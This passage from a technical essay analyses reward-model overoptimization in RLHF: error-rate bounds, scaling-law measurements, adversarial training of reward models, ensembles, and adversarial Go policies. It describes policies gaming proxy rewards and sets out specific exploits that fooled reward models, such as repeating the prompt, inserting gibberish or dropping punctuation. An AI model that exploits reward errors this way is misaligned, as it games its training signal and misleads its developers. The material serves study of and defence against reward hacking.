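As in the earlier example, a reward model that wrongly gives the top score to 0.1% of answers has a 63% chance of misleading best-of-1,000 selection. Reducing this chance to 1% requires an error rate $p$ of about 0.001%, found by solving $1-(1-p)^{1000}=0.01$. In the realizable case of PAC learning, the data needed grows in proportion to one over the error, so a hundredfold lower error rate requires about 100 times the data. Under the general agnostic rate, where the data needed grows as one over the error squared, it would require 10,000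 times the data, and no amount would bring the error below that of the best model in the class.

| Answers compared | Chance of selecting an error at a 0.1% rate | Error rate that holds the chance to 1% | Data needed, relative to a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.001% | 100 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

This calculation applies to selecting answers from a distribution, not to perturbing an input. Under selection, an error matters in proportion to how often the original policy produces it, so an error that occurs once in a million answers rarely appears among the candidates in best-of-10 selection. In the perturbation model, a single bad point in $U(x)$ counts as a failure, however unlikely it is to arise by chance.

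Reinforcement learning has features of both. It begins by making some of the original policy's answers more likely, but over many updates it can reach answers that the original policy would almost never write. A limit on the KL divergence restricts this less than one might expect. To put a share $q$ of its answers in a set that originally had probability $p$, a policy needs a divergence of at least

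$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With $p=0.1\%$, a policy 5.9 nats from the original could consist of errors 90% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000 selection at the same divergence. To keep the share of errors at or below 1% for every policy within 5.9 nats, $p$ would have to be about $10^{-259}$. No dataset could ensure a value that small, so a useful guarantee has to assume something about how the optimizer searches or limit how much it can raise the probability of any one answer.

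### How a small average error becomes a large loss

The average size of a proxy's errors is a poor predictor of the result of optimizing it. Suppose the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. One proxy adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 to every score. Another is exact except that it gives a score of 6 to a random 0.1% of answers. The mean squared error is 1 for the noisy proxy and 0.037 for the one with rare errors. The table gives the average true quality of the selected answer.

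| Answers compared | Perfect proxy | Noise in every score | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Optimizing the noisy proxy loses a constant share of the possible gain but keeps improving true quality, while optimizing the proxy with rare errors works better at first and then loses its gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the general result that, with independent normal noise, the expected true gain equals the proxy gain times the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true quality. Further optimization is therefore never harmful under this kind of noise.

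Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how large the loss can become. Let $s^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the original policy, with scores between 0 and 1. Best-of-$N$ selection makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely as before, because each of the $N$ draws has only the original chance of producing it. The mean squared error on selected answers is therefore at most $Ns^2$, and the average absolute error is at most

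$$s\sqrt N .$$

With $s=0.05$, the limit is 0.5 for 100 answers. For 400 answers it is 1, the whole range of scores. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss grows at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. To keep $s\sqrt N$ constant, $s^2$ must be proportional to $1/N$. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, the number of examples needed again grows in proportion to $N$.

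Comparing few answers also causes a loss, because the sample may not contain a good one. The best choice of $N$ balances the two losses and leaves a total loss of order $s^{2/3}$, about 0.14 for $s=0.05$. A better selection rule can reduce this to order $s$ if good answers are reasonably common under the original policy.

Their rule keeps the search from concentrating too heavily on the highest scores. Each answer gets the weight

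$$\max\Big\{\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{c},\,0\Big\},$$

where $c$ sets the degree of caution and $\lambda$ makes the weights average 1. For four answers with scores 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and $c=0.2$, the threshold $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The rule picks the top answer 75% of the time and the next one 25% of the time, whereas best-of-4 selection always picks the top one. As long as the average score is at least $c$, no answer becomes more than $1/c=5$ times as likely as under the original policy. An error that affects 0.1% of answers is then selected at most about 0.5% of the time, no matter how many answers the program compares.

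On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-$N$ selection rose and then fell as $N$ grew, but it did not fall under the cautious rule. The rule needs no extra training data, but it limits how much more likely the best answers can become. The right value of $c$ depends on the reward model's error and on how common good answers are, and a developer knows neither exactly.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a similar bound for policies trained by reinforcement learning. The error under the new policy depends on the reward model's training error multiplied by a coefficient that grows as the policy moves away from the training data.

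How quickly larger errors become rarer also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger errors become rarer only slowly, some policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward without being any better than the original policy, even under a KL penalty. For example, suppose a proxy overrates an answer by more than $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$. A policy could give 0.1% of its probability to answers overrated by more than a million, which originally had a probability of $10^{-12}$. Its average proxy score would rise by at least 1,000 at a divergence of only 0.02 nats. With normally distributed errors, the same divergence could raise the average by at most $\sqrt{2\times0.02}=0.2$ standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues measured reward models whose errors appeared to be light-tailed, but they warn that the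 errors of future reward sources might not be.

### Measured overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality rises and then falls under optimization, which they call overoptimization. Human judgments at the scale they needed would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies using best-of-$N$ selection or reinforcement learning.

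As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-$N$ selection followed the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$, where the gain is $a^2/(4b)$, so halving $b$ doubles both the best distance and the best gain. The formula, chosen from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$ in the formula. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

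More data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped substantially, whereas four passes through the same data were no better than one. Weak evidence also suggested that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstood optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. In this setting, robustness and ordinary accuracy therefore seemed to improve together.

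The same pattern appears in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

In a later replication, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the role of data more precisely. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest gold score for any $N$. This peak rose linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for one based on $\log M$,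 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The $\log M$ formula fitted the larger proxies less well than $\sqrt{\log M}$ did.

Their theory gives a reason for the slow growth. It treats the true quality of possible answers as independent normal values with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons says something about at most $2M$ answers, and only a share $p$ of these is relevant to a new prompt. Choosing the best of $m$ normal values gains at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ on average. Combining this with the limit from a divergence budget of $K$, they prove that no method can gain more than

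$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}} .$$

If every answer is relevant ($p=1$), increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the data limit on the gain by only 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

The formula also implies that the budget should grow like $\ln(pM)$. The divergence of best-of-$N$ selection is close to $\ln N-1$, so ten times the data allows us to compare about ten times as many answers. The calculation with rare errors gave the same proportion. In both cases, the data needed grow exponentially with the divergence.

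The experiment is a limited guide to what a developer would need. Aouad and colleagues increased the training data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts. Adding comparisons on the same prompts might have a different effect. They also used the gold scores to find the best $N$, which a developer could not do without a reliable measure of true quality.

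### Adversarial training of reward models

Developers can correct a proxy's errors by collecting more random comparisons, or by searching for the errors and training on them, as adversarial training does for images. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (*Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. Such disagreement suggests an answer is unlike the training data and probably bad. They used this attack on three leading reward models and asked four people and two language models to judge the results. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer.

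| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation.

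To make a reward model more robust, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training set, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an adversarial one. They then trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning against the resulting model kept improving the language model for two to three times as many steps as before. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

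The extra pairs needed no human labels, but the process took 672 hours of processor time instead of 224. The process delayed the decline more than it raised the best result. Adding far more than 1,000 pairs made the final language model worse, possibly because the adversarial answers were too similar.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) came closer to the perturbation model in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They edited a rejected answer step by step until it scored higher than the preferred one, or inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer to see whether its score rose. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on a combination of such changes and small perturbations of the model's internal representation of words.

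| | Ordinary training | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Success of simple character and word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Success of word swaps chosen using the model's gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Success of word swaps proposed by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Success of inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |
| Average accuracy on ordinary comparisons | 63.3% | 62.9% |

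The model lost only 0.4 points of ordinary accuracy, far less than robust image classifiers usually lose, but it also gained much less robustness. Most attacks still succeeded when allowed up to 512 edits. Training against one attack often failed to protect the model against others. Training only against gradient-based swaps reduced their success rate to 68.3%, but swaps proposed by another language model still worked 97.0% of the time.

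Even this partial robustness helped in reinforcement learning. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, an AI judge preferred answers from the policy trained with the more robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons and answers from the policy trained with the ordinary one in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The policy trained with the more robust reward model also stayed closer to the original.

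### Combining several reward models

For classifiers, a vote among robust minimizers avoids the need for extra data in the worst case. A similar vote could in principle make a reward model much more reliable. Suppose three reward models each wrongly give the top score to 0.1% of answers, their errors are independent, and each answer is scored by the median of the three. The median is wrong only when at least two models are, or for 0.0003% of answers. The chance of selecting an error among 1,000 answers falls from 63% with one model to 0.3% with the median. But if all three models share a tenth of their errors, the chance with the median is about 10%.

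Real reward models share errors. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), groups of reward models can substantially reduce overoptimization, especially if the members started from different pretrained models, but some failures affect every member. The theorem on voting relies on each member being right about every perturbation of its own training examples, and ordinary reward models don't have this property. Running or training several models also takes more computation, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes.

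Penalizing answers on which the models disagree also has limits. Bukharin and colleagues compared two reward models and found that the size of their disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality on ordinary answers ($-0.05$), but a strong negative correlation on adversarial ones ($-0.70$). Disagreement can therefore expose extreme failures, but penalizing it throughout training mostly adds noise. The researchers' attack also depends on disagreement, so it misses bad answers that every model overrates.

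### Repeated attack and defence in Go

The board game Go is a useful test outside images because every game has a clear winner. Go programs learn to estimate who is winning from a position, and this estimate is a proxy for the actual result. KataGo, a leading open-source program, plays far better than any person. Yet adversaries trained against it won 97% of their games by steering it into positions it misjudged, although amateurs could beat those adversaries.

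*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a little training on such positions was enough for a Go program to stop a fixed adversary, but the adversary won again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) therefore spent nine rounds alternately training adversaries and training a program to resist them. The final program beat nearly all the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the program, won 81% of games against it.

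That adversary's win rate fell to 4% when the program searched eight times as much before each move. Another adversary, trained with 26% as much computation as the program, still won 42% of games when the program searched far longer. Most of the successful attacks were variations on one idea that people find easy to counter, so the program had apparently learned to resist particular versions of the idea rather than the idea itself.

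The defence also took 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to train the program to resist them. In ordinary play, the defended program lost 66% of its games to the original version. A perfect Go player would be both robust and strong, so the two don't conflict in the game itself, and this loss of strength must come from the training. Some of it may have nothing to do with robustness, because Tseng and colleagues also simplified other training settings.

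### How expensive a robust proxy would be

On a pessimistic reading, robust proxies will need far more data and lose some ordinary accuracy. The data estimate follows from the error rates above and fits the slow gains that Aouad and colleagues measured. The accuracy loss could come from the conflict between robustness and accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues proved for weak features. For example, people may prefer longer and better-formatted answers partly because these tend to be more careful. A reward model that uses length and formatting predicts ordinary preferences better, but a language model can easily add both without being more careful. A robust reward model would have to give these features less weight, and its ordinary accuracy would fall if the remaining features did not determine quality.

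So far, adversarially trained reward models have shown little loss of accuracy, but they are also only slightly robust. Robust image classifiers lost more accuracy as the perturbation radius grew, so reward models might lose more if they had to resist stronger attacks.

On the optimistic reading, developers need only a modest amount of extra data if they target it. The hundredfold estimate assumes that they label randomly chosen answers. If 0.1% of answers are errors, they find one per 1,000 labels. If they label only the top-scoring answer from each group of 1,000, they find one about every 1.6 labels. At an error rate of 0.001%, they need 100,000 labels to find an error by random selection and 100 by labelling the top scorers. Searching for errors reduces the number of labels by a factor of up to 1,000, but the computer must generate and score 1,000 answers for each label. The experiments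 show the same shift from data to computation. Bukharin and colleagues needed only 1,000 extra pairs but three times the processor time, and in Go the search for attacks took far more computation than the defence.

The number of labels also depends on how many kinds of error there are. Suppose developers want to reduce the 0.1% to 0.001%, and each correction completely removes one kind of error. They need ten corrections if there are ten equally common kinds, and 990 if there are 1,000.

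The evidence on how widely a correction generalizes is mixed. In Go, new variations of a familiar attack kept working. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found more transfer in language models. It trained a detector to recognize exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activity, and training the detector in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacking and a defending language model against each other, and the defender's resistance to held-out attacks rose almost steadily. However, these attacks were instructions hidden in the defender's input, not answers designed to fool a reward model.

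Retraining during optimization therefore seems likely to remove many common errors with a modest number of labels. The evidence that it can stop a new optimizer that searches hard for errors is much weaker. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after their own attack method failed, whereas the Go program failed against a newly trained adversary. The labels must also be correct. Llama 405B labeled only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron as successful, compared with 83% for people, so developers who relied on its labels would have left many errors uncorrected.

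### Where the theorems' assumptions fail

The theorems on robust learning assume that the learner knows the perturbation set and can minimize errors over all of it. Nobody can list all the answers that a language model might eventually write for a reward model to score, because they depend on the prompts, the training algorithm and the number of updates. Developers can test the reward model only on answers that some search has already found, and another search may find others.

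These answers also change as the optimizer learns. The proof for bagging assumes that a test example is interchangeable with the training examples because both come from the same distribution. That assumption fails for an answer that a policy has learned to write because the reward model overrates it. Each retrained reward model also has new errors for the policy to exploit.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this shift by giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy has become more likely to write. If the policy has become 100 times as likely to write some kind of answer, a comparison involving that kind can count 100 times as much. This uses the existing labels better, but it cannot supply missing ones. An answer that originally appeared once in a million samples will probably be absent from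 a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, in which case reweighting cannot correct the reward model's score for it. Developers need new comparisons from the current policy, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a move toward collecting them repeatedly during training.

Robust training for images assumes that a small change to a photograph leaves its class unchanged. This assumption also fails for text, because changing one word can make a correct answer wrong. A reward model that gave similar scores to all similar answers would therefore score some wrong answers almost the same as correct ones. Robust training for text needs an independent judgment of which changes matter, whereas for images it is usually enough to measure how far the altered image is from the original.

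Finally, the realizable case assumes that some model in the class is right about everything the adversary can reach. Human judgments of unusual answers may be inconsistent or mistaken, and the guarantee then compares the learner only with the best model in the class. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that remain wrong in this way. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable optimizer of a fixed, misspecified objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while limiting its capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. Developers who cannot make a proxy robust enough can therefore optimize it less, but they give up some of the improvement a better proxy would have allowed.
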